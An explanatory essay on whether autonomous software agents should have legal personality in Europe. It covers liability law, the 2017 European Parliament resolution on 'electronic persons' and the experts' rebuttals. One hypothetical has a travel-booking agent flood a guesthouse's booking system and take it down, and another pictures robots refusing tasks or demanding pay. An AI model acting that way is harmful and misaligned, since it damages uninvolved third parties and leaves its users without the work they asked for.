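# Legal personhood and liability for autonomous software agents in Europe

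## What is a legal person, and how does the law hold people liable for machines?

Legal personality for software agents is the idea that a computer program able to act without step-by-step instructions could hold rights and duties in its own name, much as a company does. The European debate has mostly concerned liability, since a person harmed by such a program could claim against the program itself. The European Parliament brought the idea into EU politics in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. Estonia has worked on its own proposals since that year. No European state has yet made a program a legal person. To judge whether one should, a reader needs to know what makes something a legal person and how courts decide who pays for damage.

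### Persons in law

A legal person is anyone or anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. It can be a human being, whom lawyers call a natural person, or an artificial person such as a company, university, town or state. Many European codes, including Estonia's, use the term "legal person" only for organisations. Legal theorists use it for both humans and organisations, and people who ask whether an AI system could be a legal person mean it in this wider sense.

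*An Act on the General Part of the Civil Code* (2002), from Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, gives every human being the same unlimited capacity to hold civil rights and obligations, from live birth until death. A private company gets this capacity only when it is entered in a public register. It may then hold any civil right or obligation except those that only a human can have, so it can own a warehouse but cannot marry. The Act treats the board's actions as the company's own. Under the Act's 2023 wording, only natural persons with full legal capacity may sit on a management board, unless another law provides otherwise, so humans normally make an Estonian company's decisions. A program with its own legal personality might not have humans making its decisions, which makes the comparison with companies weaker than it first looks.

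Holding a right is also different from being able to use it. A newborn can own a house but cannot sell it; a parent or guardian has to act in the child's name. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) calls the infant a passive legal person and the competent adult an active one. The adult makes binding decisions alone and answers for the consequences.

The same book contains the most useful account of legal personality for thinking about AI. Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, finds the traditional view too crude. It treats whoever holds, or could hold, any legal right or duty as a legal person, and everything else as a thing. But animal-welfare laws arguably give animals rights, and hardly any lawyer thinks a cow is a legal person. Slaves were not persons for most legal purposes, yet the criminal law held them responsible for their crimes. Kurki instead describes personality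 as a bundle of separate elements: protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, the capacity to be a party to a contract, standing in court, immunity from being owned, the power to make contracts without a representative, and responsibility for harm. Humans and companies have nearly all of these. Lawmakers could give another entity a few of their choosing. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) uses the bundle theory to examine partial legal capacity, a status with only certain legal powers, which has roots in German civil law.

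A Virginia statute on delivery robots shows why the bundle matters more than the label. It gives a robot on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", which some scholars have read as a grant of rights to a machine. Kurki doubts this reading, because the statute also describes bicycles as having rights, and a driver who crushed a robot would presumably owe compensation to its owner. The robot cannot own the money, sue for it or be sued.

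*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives a short working list of what legal persons can do: enter into contracts, sue and be sued, and own property. These are the powers that matter for liability, and each is of little use to a victim without the others. If a court could order a program to pay but the program could not own anything, the victim would be unable to collect.

A legislature may grant these powers because it thinks the recipient deserves them, which is the accepted moral ground for granting them to humans. Companies receive them for a practical reason, since trade is easier if a business can own assets and make contracts under one name while its shareholders change. Medieval Church law also had a practical reason to treat organisations as persons. Monks could not own property, so the law had to find a way for monasteries to own it. Pope Innocent IV declared such bodies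 to be fictional persons, which could have their own assets but could not be excommunicated.

A legislature can grant powers on practical grounds without deciding whether the recipient has an inner life. This is useful because *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports continuing disagreement over what consciousness is, and over whether sentience or moral agency alone would be enough for personhood. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) bases its entire proposal on being able to leave these questions open. It treats personhood as a set of obligations that a society can separate and recombine for each kind of entity. It compares a harmful AI agent without an owner to a ship, which creditors in some legal systems can pursue directly even though it has no inner life.

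Scholars disagree about how far this freedom goes. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales hold that an AI system becomes a legal person as soon as a competent authority decides that it is one. Kurki thinks there must be some limit, and asks what it would even mean to make a single sip of coffee a person. He argues that a legal person must at least have interests, so that things can go well or badly for it, and that an active one must also be capable of rational, intentional action. He allows that AI systems might qualify. The disagreement matters less for liability than one might expect, because a legislature could attach what Kurki calls a legal platform, a bundle of rights and duties under one name, to the operation of a program. It could put money in that platform whether or not philosophers agreed that the program itself was the person.

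### What a software agent does

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps itself. It is typically built around a large language model, the kind of model that runs chatbots. Suppose a woman in Tartu needs to be in Brussels for a meeting on Tuesday. She tells an agent to arrange the trip for under 400 euros and gives it access to her payment card. The agent searches for flights and picks one from the results. If the fare has gone up by the time the agent reaches the payment page, it tries another airline. It fills in her details, pays, and then looks for a room near the meeting. Neither she nor the company that built the agent wrote out these steps. A ticket machine also takes money and issues tickets, but it follows a sequence that its programmers fixed beforehand.

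In AI regulation, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market is the provider, and the woman who uses it for her own purposes is the deployer. The airline and the hotel are outsiders who may not know they are dealing with a program.

Lawyers used the word "agent" before software engineers did, to mean a person with legal authority to act for someone else, such as a daughter who sells her father's flat under a power of attorney. The sale binds the father because the law recognises her authority. A software agent does work that looks similar, but the name gives it no legal authority. Whether its bookings bind anyone, and on what basis, has to be argued. Kurki sets out the three categories into which scholars have commonly sorted the answers: the program is a tool, a representative, or a legal person in its own right.

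### The ways to make someone pay

Contract liability arises when someone breaks a promise that the law enforces. If the agent reserves a room on terms that bind the traveller and she never turns up, the hotel's claim for the price rests on the contract. Liability for damage, which lawyers call tort or delict, needs no prior agreement. For example, the agent might get no answer from a small guesthouse and then send thousands of requests to the guesthouse's booking system, taking it down for a day. The guesthouse would lose money even though it has no contract with the traveller.

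The Estonian Law of Obligations Act keeps these claims apart. In the English translation published by Riigi Teataja, the state gazette, a victim generally cannot use the rules on unlawful damage to claim for a broken contract unless the breach kills or injures someone or harms their health. The separation matters for AI because the difficulty in a contract claim is deciding whether the traveller agreed to anything, while in a damage claim it is deciding whether anyone did something that makes them liable.

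European lawyers broadly agree on what can make a person liable for damage. Oertel (2024) quotes the basic rule of the Principles of European Tort Law, a model text that scholars wrote and no parliament has enacted. Under this rule, a person is liable for damage caused by their fault, by their abnormally dangerous activity, or by their helper in the course of the helper's work. A person can also be liable under the separate rules on product liability.

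Fault liability is the ordinary rule: people pay for damage that they cause carelessly or on purpose. A driver who reads a message and runs into a garden wall is at fault. Estonian law makes things easier for the victim than one might expect, since the person who unlawfully caused the damage escapes only by proving that they were not to blame. (For cars it goes further still. Whoever is in possession of the vehicle pays for most damage from its operation even without fault, so the owner of the wall need not argue about the message.)

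Under strict liability, a person pays whether or not they were at fault. In Estonia, for example, the keeper of a dog that bites a visitor is liable even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. *Regulation of Strict Liability in the CFR* (Lahe, 2010) traces how strict liability spread across Europe, largely with machinery. Prussia imposed it on railways in 1838. In 1896, France's highest civil court awarded compensation to the widow of a man killed at work, without proof that the company was at fault. Germany made the keepers of motor vehicles strictly liable in 1909 and the keepers of aircraft in 1922. Each time, lawmakers or judges responded to a dangerous new machine by making a human or a company liable for the harm it caused, without making the machine a legal person.

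Most countries list the things and activities to which strict liability applies. Estonia also has a general rule for any "major source of danger", meaning a thing or activity that may cause major or frequent damage even when a specialist handles it with due care. Lahe favours such a rule because it can cover new technology without amendment, but found that Estonian courts had been timid in applying it. They refused to apply it to a car-park barrier that came down on someone's head, a burst water pipe, and an industrial roller conveyor with a moving chain that could trap a worker's hand. These judgments suggest that a program that books hotels is unlikely to qualify as a major source of danger.

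Vicarious liability makes one person pay for damage another causes while acting on their behalf. If a removal firm's employee carelessly drops a piano on a neighbour's bicycle, the firm must compensate the neighbour. The firm can be liable without having been careless itself, but according to Lahe, the Estonian Supreme Court held in 2005 that an employer is liable only if the worker's own act was wrongful. The rule for parents is stricter. Under the Act in Riigi Teataja, children under 14 are not normally liable for damage they cause, and their parents must pay for unlawful damage even if the parents were not at fault. European law thus already has a rule for damage caused by those who make their own choices but usually cannot be held liable for them.

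Product liability falls on the producer of a defective product. If a car's brakes fail because of a defect, the maker of the brakes can owe compensation to the people injured. They have to show the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless. An EU directive of 1985 shaped these rules across Europe, and the EU adopted a replacement in 2024.

### The alleged liability gap

The worry is usually called the "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias used in 2004 to describe a problem with machines that learn (Santoni de Sio, 2021). In the guesthouse case, the argument is that the guesthouse bears its own loss because no liability rule applies. The traveller sensibly asked for a hotel room and had no reason to expect a flood of requests. The provider tested the agent with proper care and never saw it behave like this. The agent chose its own steps in a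 situation that nobody had planned for. If neither the traveller nor the provider was careless, there is no fault liability. Vicarious liability also seems to fail, because the rule applies to engaging another *person*, and a program is not one. The rule on major sources of danger covers death, injury, damage to health and damage to things, so it would not cover a day's lost bookings even if a court thought the agent dangerous enough. Product liability requires a defect, and it mainly protects life, health and property.

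A liability gap arises when damage occurs but no existing person can be made to pay for it under ordinary rules. Some advocates of legal status for AI want to close this gap by making the agent itself owe the compensation.

One doubtful step in the argument is the assumption that if nobody is to blame, nobody has to pay. It may well be true that nobody is to blame for what the agent did, but the law can hold people liable without blaming them. Dog owners, for example, pay for bites that they could not have predicted. Unpredictable behaviour creates a gap in liability only where no strict liability rule applies, and legislators can write new ones. Kurki lists insurance and no-fault compensation schemes among the other remedies that scholars have proposed.

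The other doubtful step is the claim that nobody could foresee the harm. No one may have foreseen this agent overloading this guesthouse on this night. But it is much easier to foresee that agents sometimes repeat a failing action far too often, and a court might well find it careless to sell or use one without a limit on its requests. How often the argument succeeds depends on which of these descriptions a judge adopts, and it will succeed less often as providers and deployers learn how their agents go wrong. Establishing whether the gap exists therefore requires evidence about what present law covers and what damage agents in use actually cause, and the software's autonomy is not enough to prove it.

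## What did the European Parliament ask for in 2017?

In January 2015 the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on the legal questions that robots and AI raise. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, wrote the resulting report. On 31 May 2016 she put the idea of "electronic persons" to the committee in her *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016). The committee amended her text heavily and approved it on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Delvaux, 2017, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*). The full chamber made further changes and on 16 February adopted the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (European Parliament, 2017).

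The resolution contains two requests that people often confuse. Members asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules for robots, with compulsory insurance and a back-up fund to pay victims. They also asked it to study a list of options when it assessed the likely effects of such a law, the last of which was electronic personality.

### Why members thought the law fell short

Parliament's argument starts from autonomy, which it defined as a robot's ability to take decisions and carry them out in the world without outside control. It called this autonomy purely technological, so it made no claim about minds. Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a tool in somebody's hands. Fault rules hold a manufacturer, operator, owner or user liable if they caused the harm and could have foreseen and avoided it. If the robot made the decision itself,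 those rules might not identify anyone who has to pay.

Members also found the EU's 1985 product liability directive too narrow. They read it as covering only manufacturing defects and requiring victims to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. They expected robots that learn from their own experience to make this problem worse, because nobody could foresee how they would behave. Members went further on contracts, holding that machines able to choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude agreements "make the traditional rules inapplicable".

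In the recitals, the lettered reasons at the head of the resolution, members made the liability-gap argument that traditional rules "will not suffice" when a robot causes damage. The main reply to it is in the same recitals, where members accepted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. The recitals give no example of a victim whom the gap had left without compensation.

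The committee had already softened Delvaux's version. Delvaux had called for rules on how a machine itself could be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts, and thought it increasingly urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal status. She asked whether the law should class them as natural persons, legal persons, animals, objects or something new. The adopted recitals raise the question of whether new rules are necessary to clarify the liability of the "various actors" involved, and mention a possible new legal category only in general terms.

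Under the adopted text, a robot's greater autonomy and longer training increase the responsibility of whoever trained it. The members added that, at least for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". The draft would instead have reduced the other parties' responsibility as a robot became more able to learn or decide for itself, leaving some responsibility with the robot or with nobody.

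Another change weakened the request. Delvaux had wanted strict liability as the general rule, so that a victim would have to prove only the damage and its link to the robot's behaviour. This was the most direct way to close the gap that the members described, but the European Parliament let the Commission choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person best able to reduce the risk and deal with its effects.

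### Insurance, funds and a register

In paragraph 59, members asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" and gave six examples, lettered (a) to (f).

Point (a) is compulsory insurance, which would cover damage that producers' or owners' robots might cause, much as car owners' insurance already does for cars. The draft applied this to robots generally, while the adopted version limits it to specific categories "where relevant and necessary". Members noted that motor insurance covers the acts and failures of human drivers, whereas insurance for robots would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible.

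Point (b) is a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covers. In Delvaux's draft, the fund would also have allowed financial operations "in the interests of the robot", including investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. A robot could thus have built up money from its own work. The committee deleted this part but kept the words "not only" before the first purpose, so the adopted text has a "not only" with no second purpose after it.

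Under point (c), manufacturers, programmers, owners or users could have limited liability if they paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance. The draft is clearer about how the limit would work. Suppose a warehouse robot starts a fire that burns a worker and destroys a neighbouring firm's stock, worth 300,000 euros. If the robot's fund holds 100,000 euros, the firm can claim at most 100,000 euros for its stock. The limit does not apply to the worker's injuries.

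The adopted point (c) omits this distinction, but other parts of the resolution partly retain it. Point (e) still mentions limits on liability for property damage, and elsewhere members insisted that no future law should restrict compensation for other kinds of damage merely because a non-human agent caused it. Neither version specifies who would pay the worker once the fund was empty, though the contributors are the obvious candidates.

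Point (d) leaves open whether there should be one general fund for all smart autonomous robots or a separate fund for each category. Contributors might pay once, when a robot goes on the market, or regularly during its lifetime. Even a separate fund would be shared by all the robots in a category, such as delivery robots, so one manufacturer's accidents could use up money that its competitors had paid in.

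Point (e) would link each robot to its fund through a registration number in an EU register. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up the type of fund, the limits on liability for property damage, and the names and functions of the contributors. A supplier can find similar information about a company in a commercial register before giving it credit.

A legislature could enact points (a) to (e) without making any robot a person. Together they would provide a registered identity, a pool of money and limited liability for those who paid in, which is much of what a business gains by forming a company. They come close to what Kurki calls a legal platform. If they worked, most victims would receive compensation before anyone had to ask whether the robot owed it.

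### Electronic persons

Point (f) made the resolution famous. According to Genethique's *European Parliament*, an article on a bioethics advocacy site, its final wording came from a compromise amendment that the committee adopted on 12 January 2017. The full chamber kept that wording.

| | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When the status would come | No time given | "in the long run" |
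| Which robots would have it | "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" | The same |
| What it would bring | "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good any damage | Being "responsible for making good any damage they may cause" |
| Where it would apply | "applying" it where robots make "smart autonomous decisions" or deal with others independently | "possibly applying" it where robots make "autonomous decisions" or deal with others independently |

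The committee postponed the status, made its scope more tentative and removed the word "rights". The phrase "specific rights and obligations" could have covered almost anything, while the adopted version is about paying for damage. To help victims, the status would still have required some capacity to own property and be a party in court, or a fund that served the same purpose. Members did not say which they had in mind, and paragraph 59 does not make the electronic person the owner of the fund in points (b) to (e).

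The part of the resolution that mattered most for legislation was an annex setting out what the directive should contain. In it, the European Parliament asked for a common definition of smart robots, a register, compulsory insurance and a fund, but not for electronic personality.

Delvaux did not mention electronic personality in her opening speech when she defended the report in the chamber on 15 February. The European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017) reproduces the debate in the speakers' own languages. She began by stressing that robots are not humans and that nobody proposed to treat them as humans. She argued for action on the grounds that robots were already on the market and laboratories were developing more autonomous ones, so the debate should not stay among scientists and engineers. She named strict liability and risk management as the two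 options for liability, and thought it essential only that someone repaired the damage.

Delvaux gave a fuller justification in the explanatory statement that accompanied both versions of her report. She argued that producers and consumers needed to know who was responsible for a robot's actions, and that this might eventually require clarifying the legal capacity or status of robots. She also argued that EU countries were developing different laws, which would make it harder to develop robots across borders. The second argument is a good reason for a common rule on liability, but it does not favour electronic personality over any other common rule.

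Opponents attacked point (f) in the chamber. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, called electronic persons "pure science fiction" because robots are not humans. A study for the European Parliament on Delvaux's draft had already warned against a legal personality "based on science fiction". The difference from humans is a weak legal objection, since companies have legal personality without being human.

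Kaja Kallas, a liberal who was later Estonia's prime minister, made a better argument. She said people cannot be active and empowered users of robots if the law shifts all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers when something goes wrong. She was worried about how liability rules affect behaviour, and raised this concern against both strict liability and electronic personality. Her argument is weaker against strict liability, because a legislator can make the user strictly liable. Experts argued against point (f) in an open letter the following year.

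### Robots, and programs without a body

Parliament wanted a common EU definition of a "smart robot" and listed five characteristics for the Commission to take into account. Such a robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment. It adapts its behaviour to that environment and is not alive in the biological sense. The ability to learn from experience is an optional criterion. The robot must have "at least a minor physical support", whereas Delvaux's draft had required a physical support.

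The optional criterion fits badly with the reasons for the resolution. Members thought present law inadequate largely because robots that learn are unpredictable, yet a machine that never learns anything could meet their definition. (The annex has its own list of characteristics, in which learning is no longer optional.)

The physical criterion matters more for software agents. The travel-booking program in the earlier example has no body and runs on computers in a data centre. The most natural reading of the criterion is that a smart robot must have at least a small body of its own, so the program is not one. One could argue that the computers are its minor physical support, but then the criterion would exclude nothing, because every program runs on some hardware.

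Other parts of the text are broader. The members wrote of "robots, bots, androids and other manifestations" of AI in their introduction, and wanted legislation on questions connected with both robotics and AI. Their recital about machines that negotiate and conclude contracts describes software at least as well as physical robots. In the debate, Michał Boni, who had written the civil liberties committee's opinion, even spoke of registering "all artificial intelligence".

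Paragraph 59, however, refers only to robots. A general law on AI liability could therefore have covered a program without a body, while leaving it outside the group that might one day become electronic persons. People who cite the resolution to support legal personality for today's software agents are extending it to something Parliament left out of its definition.

### The vote and its legal force

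Sources differ on the final vote. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, Insurance Journal (2017) and EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) give 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions for the resolution as a whole. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in its database of procedures, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. Parltrack, a site that republishes Parliament's records, repeats the summary.

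The first set of figures is probably right because the news reports agree on it, although they may all have taken it from the same announcement. The source of the other set is unclear, but whoever wrote the summary may have copied the result of a different vote. The European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of the day's minutes, lists 28 roll-call votes on Delvaux's report, only one of which was on the whole resolution. Either count was enough to pass the request, which needed a majority of all members, or 376 out of 751 in 2017.

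Delvaux was unhappy with the result, mainly because of what Parliament had removed. Her committee had wanted to examine a tax on the work of robots and open a debate on a general basic income, but members deleted both passages. She complained that they "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market", according to Insurance Journal. Members also removed point (g) of paragraph 59, on a way for consumers to claim jointly against the makers of malfunctioning machines. Joint claims would have helped people whose individual losses were too small to justify a lawsuit.

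The resolution asked the Commission for a proposal and did not itself change the law. Under the EU treaties, the Commission normally has the sole right to propose legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament request a proposal. EU Reporter explained on the day of the vote that the Commission did not have to follow the recommendations but had to give reasons if it refused. If the Commission had agreed, the Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, would still have had to pass the directive. Each member state would then have had to write the rules into its own law.

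The EU did not give robots legal personality in 2017, although press coverage could give the impression that it had. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘* described the text after the committee vote as a "resolution to grant robots legal status". MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* quoted the phrase "specific rights and obligations" as part of what the committee had approved, when the committee had replaced it. Genethique wrongly said that the initiative "obliges" the Commission to write binding directives, before adding that the Commission could decline.

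Some accounts were more careful. *Robots*, on the website of FIAMC, a federation of Catholic medical associations, described electronic personality as a long-term possibility that MEPs wanted considered. Robohub's op-ed *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) regretted that most headlines were about personhood, because its author thought the most important recommendation was the proposed code of ethics for robot designers.

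The Commission made no commitments when Parliament debated the report. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, pointed out that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots. He said the Commission was evaluating the product liability directive with new technologies in mind and consulting on liability for autonomous systems. He told members that their proposals would need "broader consultation and an in-depth analysis" before the Commission could decide whether any new law was necessary.

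## Why did experts reject electronic personality, and how well do their arguments hold?

In early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first AI strategy, and Nathalie Nevejans feared that it would include legal personality for robots. Nevejans taught law at the University of Artois, sat on the ethics committee of CNRS, the French national research centre, and had published a treatise on the law and ethics of civil robots. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned her to assess Delvaux's draft proposal, and in *European civil law rules in robotics* (Nevejans, 2016) she had advised the committee to drop electronic personality altogether.

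This time she wrote an open letter to the Commission. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) asked colleagues to sign it and said she had modelled it on one by Elon Musk. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) says she wrote it in March, while TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates it to 5 April. By 11 April it had 156 signatories from 14 European countries, Delcker (2018) reported in Politico's *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*. By 8 June it had 257, including computer scientists, law professors and heads of companies. Among them were Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. The Greek group Homo Digitalis signed as an organisation.

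The letter's signatories wanted EU rules on robots but objected to the request to consider electronic persons. In the full text, reproduced in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, they asked for a workable framework centred on protecting users and third parties. A roboticist's signature is good evidence of what robots could do in 2018, but much weaker evidence on company law, which takes up a large part of the letter.

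### Had members overrated the robots?

The signatories said the request came from a mistaken belief that nobody could prove liability for damage caused by autonomous robots. They blamed that belief on science fiction, sensational press announcements, a shallow understanding of how machines learn, and "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities" of advanced robots, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

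The experts had a good case in 2018. Delcker described the best systems of the day as each excelling at one narrow task, such as recognising images or playing the board game Go. Sophia, a talking humanoid robot, had become a citizen of Saudi Arabia, received a title from the United Nations and opened the Munich Security Conference. Sharkey told Delcker that such shows were dangerous for lawmakers, who are not engineers and have no reason to disbelieve what they see.

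This argument has aged the worst. Programs that plan and carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions are ordinary products in 2026, so anyone who opposed electronic personality mainly on technical grounds would have to reconsider. The argument was incomplete even in 2018, because Members had asked about the most sophisticated robots "in the long run", and the limits of robots at the time could not settle that question. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere, who did not sign, told Gizmodo that no existing robot remotely qualified as a person, but he still wanted lawmakers to work out the legal issues in advance.

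The letter also did not address members' worry that the rules might make no one liable, which can happen even when everybody agrees on the facts. Nevejans had been more careful in 2016, when she conceded to the committee that the cause of an accident could be harder to find when a robot learns by itself, and that whole chapters of liability law might need rethinking. Her answer was to identify which human should be liable. If a buyer uses open-source software to write an application for a robot that causes an accident, the buyer should in principle pay. If the fault lies in the robot's original algorithm, the designer or producer should pay. If the robot does damage in use or while it is still learning, she pointed to its user or owner.

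Kate Darling, a robot ethics expert at Harvard who also had not signed, gave Gizmodo a better reply to members' worries, because it holds however clever robots become. She said that a cat makes autonomous decisions too, and nobody holds it legally responsible. The roboticist Alan Winfield had made the same point more bluntly on Robohub a year earlier, calling personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist". If they are right, greater autonomy gives a legislature a reason to decide which human is responsible for a machine, but no reason to make the machine itself responsible.

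### Would a robot acquire human rights?

The legal part of the letter rejects three existing models for an electronic person. The signatories wrote that a robot would hold human rights under the natural person model, including rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship. They thought this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

In her study, Nevejans gave examples of what robots might do if they had rights. A robot sent into a hostile area might refuse to cross a dangerous stretch, a farm robot might ask for leave, and a care robot might demand a salary before looking after an elderly person. She expected such rights to destroy the market for robots, because nobody would buy machines that behaved this way.

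Her examples had some basis in Delvaux's draft, which mentioned rights for robots and payments for their services. But the committee had since removed both, so the 2018 letter quotes a paragraph about compensating for damage and then objects to rights no longer in it.

Another reply is that a legal status can impose duties without granting human rights. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that robots should have a personality "like companies have", and that this would not mean a robot was conscious or could marry another robot. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, pointed out that even companies do not have the same rights everywhere. Most EU companies, unlike companies in the United States, have no privacy rights of their own and no political rights such as freedom of speech. James Hughes, a sociologist who thinks that some future robots may deserve rights,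 told Gizmodo that the letter's argument was circular because it amounted to claiming that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights. He added that if the signatories meant that a robot's rights might conflict with people's rights, this is true of all rights.

COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops, raised the more plausible worry that once the law recognised robots as persons for one purpose, it might give them a full range of rights and duties in other areas. This could happen even if the first statute granted no rights. The American experience with companies gives this worry some support, though Pagallo's contrast with Europe suggests that rights do not spread in every legal system. A legislature could also reduce the risk by writing a closed list of powers into the statute.

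An objection about dignity underlies these disputes. Nevejans feared that calling a machine a person would blur the line between the human and the inhuman and demote humankind to the rank of a machine. The bishops objected that responsibility requires freedom, which they regard as more than autonomy. Improving a robot's performance does not address either objection, so neither has become outdated since 2018.

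The experts' arguments are weaker against a rule on compensation than against a claim about what robots are. European law has treated monasteries and companies as persons for centuries, and letting people sue a town council does not make its citizens less human. The word "personhood" is part of the problem. Maastricht University's *Should robots be given legal personhood?* describes an event where lawyers discussed the subject with a mixed audience. Many non-lawyers took legal personhood to mean being treated as a human being, and some became more open to the idea once the lawyers had explained it. A legislature could avoid much of the dignity objection by choosing another name, although Parliament itself chose "electronic persons".

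### Does a legal person need humans behind it?

The signatories rejected the company model because humans run every company and speak for it in law, whereas a robot, in their view, has no such people. They also rejected the trust model, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. They argued that trusts are complicated, that they would not solve the question of liability, and that a human trustee would still ultimately be responsible for the robot.

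Both objections come from a dilemma in Nevejans's study. She called a company without humans an empty shell. If a human stands behind the robot, she argued, the electronic person is an elaborate construction that achieves nothing. If no human does, a machine without consciousness or will would have to act in law, which she thought would remain impossible for a long time.

The critics' premises are hard to reconcile. They argue that victims can manage without electronic persons because there is always a human to hold liable. Nevejans wrote that a robot cannot take part in legal life without a human pulling its strings. But the signatories also argue that the company model fails because a robot has no human behind it. If a victim can find a human to sue, a legislature can presumably find one to represent the robot. Delvaux assumed this, and told Delcker that a robot would remain "a machine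 with a human backing it".

Electronic personality would have a legal effect even if a human represented the electronic person. A baker who turns her shop into a company may still make every decision herself, but the company has its own assets, and its creditors generally cannot take her house. Electronic personality could separate assets in the same way, though this might not be good for victims.

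Better technology strengthens the part of the company objection about directing a program, because a program is harder to direct when it makes more decisions without asking anyone. It doesn't affect the part about representation, which is easy because a court needs only a name in a register to know whom to summon. Companies have found ways to use such programs without making them persons. *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (Pagallo, 2018) gives the example of Vital, a program that a Hong Kong venture capital firm appointed to its board in 2014 for its skill at picking investments in treatments for age-related conditions. In 2016, the Finnish company Tieto gave Alicia T., another AI system, a vote in one of its management teams.

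Pagallo, who teaches law at Turin, also complained that the letter's list of models was incomplete. Scholars had proposed registers of artificial agents, insurance and a modern version of the Roman *peculium*. The *peculium* was money or property that the head of a household granted to a slave or a son under his authority, who could then do business with it. The slave was not a legal person, yet his dealings had legal effects. Pagallo sees the same two aims for slaves and robots. The master should not be ruined by the decisions of the slave or robot, and the people who deal with either need protection.

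More broadly, he argues that people on both sides confuse legal personality with the ability to create rights and obligations in business. He notes that the EU acted for almost two decades without legal personality. Oxford Faculty of Law (2019) later published a proposal for partial legal capacity, a status halfway between object and person. The letter's arguments against three models therefore do not rule out every legal status that a legislature might design.

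### Would manufacturers escape responsibility?

Nevejans told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Sharkey called Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". This objection is not among the letter's numbered arguments, but it matters more to an injured person than any of them.

The claim is doubtful as an account of manufacturers' motives. Delcker found some manufacturers and their affiliates among the supporters of electronic personality, but Patrick Schwarzkopf, who ran the robotics department of the German engineering association VDMA, opposed Delvaux's draft when it came out. He told reporters that electronic persons might come "in 50 years but not in 10 years" and that the plan would be bureaucratic and hold back the industry, according to Fortune (2016). Manufacturers could still benefit from a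 rule they had not asked for.

The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body whose members include workers' representatives, made a more careful argument about incentives. Its members were divided over legal personality when they debated AI on 31 May 2017, according to Robohub's *Livestream* (2017). Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion they adopted, wanted humans to stay in command and machines to "remain machines" (EESC press release, *Artificial Intelligence*). By January 2019 the Committee firmly opposed legal personality for robots or AI, arguing that it would weaken the preventive effect of liability law, create moral hazard and invite abuse (EESC, 2019). Moral hazard means that people take more risks when somebody else bears the cost. A company that pays for its robots' accidents has a reason to test them thoroughly, and would have less reason if the robots were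 liable instead.

The usual reply is that companies can already limit liability. The maker of a risky robot can set up a subsidiary with few assets and operate through it, and lawmakers tolerate this because limited liability encourages investment. This comparison helps less than its supporters think, because limited liability normally protects a company's shareholders, while the company itself still owes compensation from all its assets. If a robot owed the compensation instead of its maker, victims could not claim against the maker's own assets either. Every robot would then shield its maker as a separate subsidiary does, without anyone having to set one up.

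Whether makers would escape liability depends on whether robots would be liable instead of them or in addition to them. Parliament's request for electronic personality did not release anybody from liability, and Parliament listed limited liability as a separate option. A legislature could make robots liable in addition to their makers, which would give the victim another debtor without releasing any maker. However, the robot would have only the money that humans had put into it.

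In an interview for Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018), Delvaux acknowledged that consumer associations and experts feared companies might no longer answer for their products and might take bigger risks.

### Legal persons that nobody can hold to account

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson and two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis of Iowa and Tom Grant of Cambridge, published the fullest version of this objection in 2017, before the letter. Bryson (2018) writes in *How do we hold AI itself accountable* that the two lawyers had far more influence on the paper than she did.

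Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accept that a legislature can make a robot a legal person and choose which rights and duties to attach. Their argument therefore does not depend on the letter's claim that personality brings human rights with it. They object that the duties would be very hard to enforce. They warn that people could use robots to shield themselves from liability, and that robots could violate people's rights without anyone being able to hold the robots to account.

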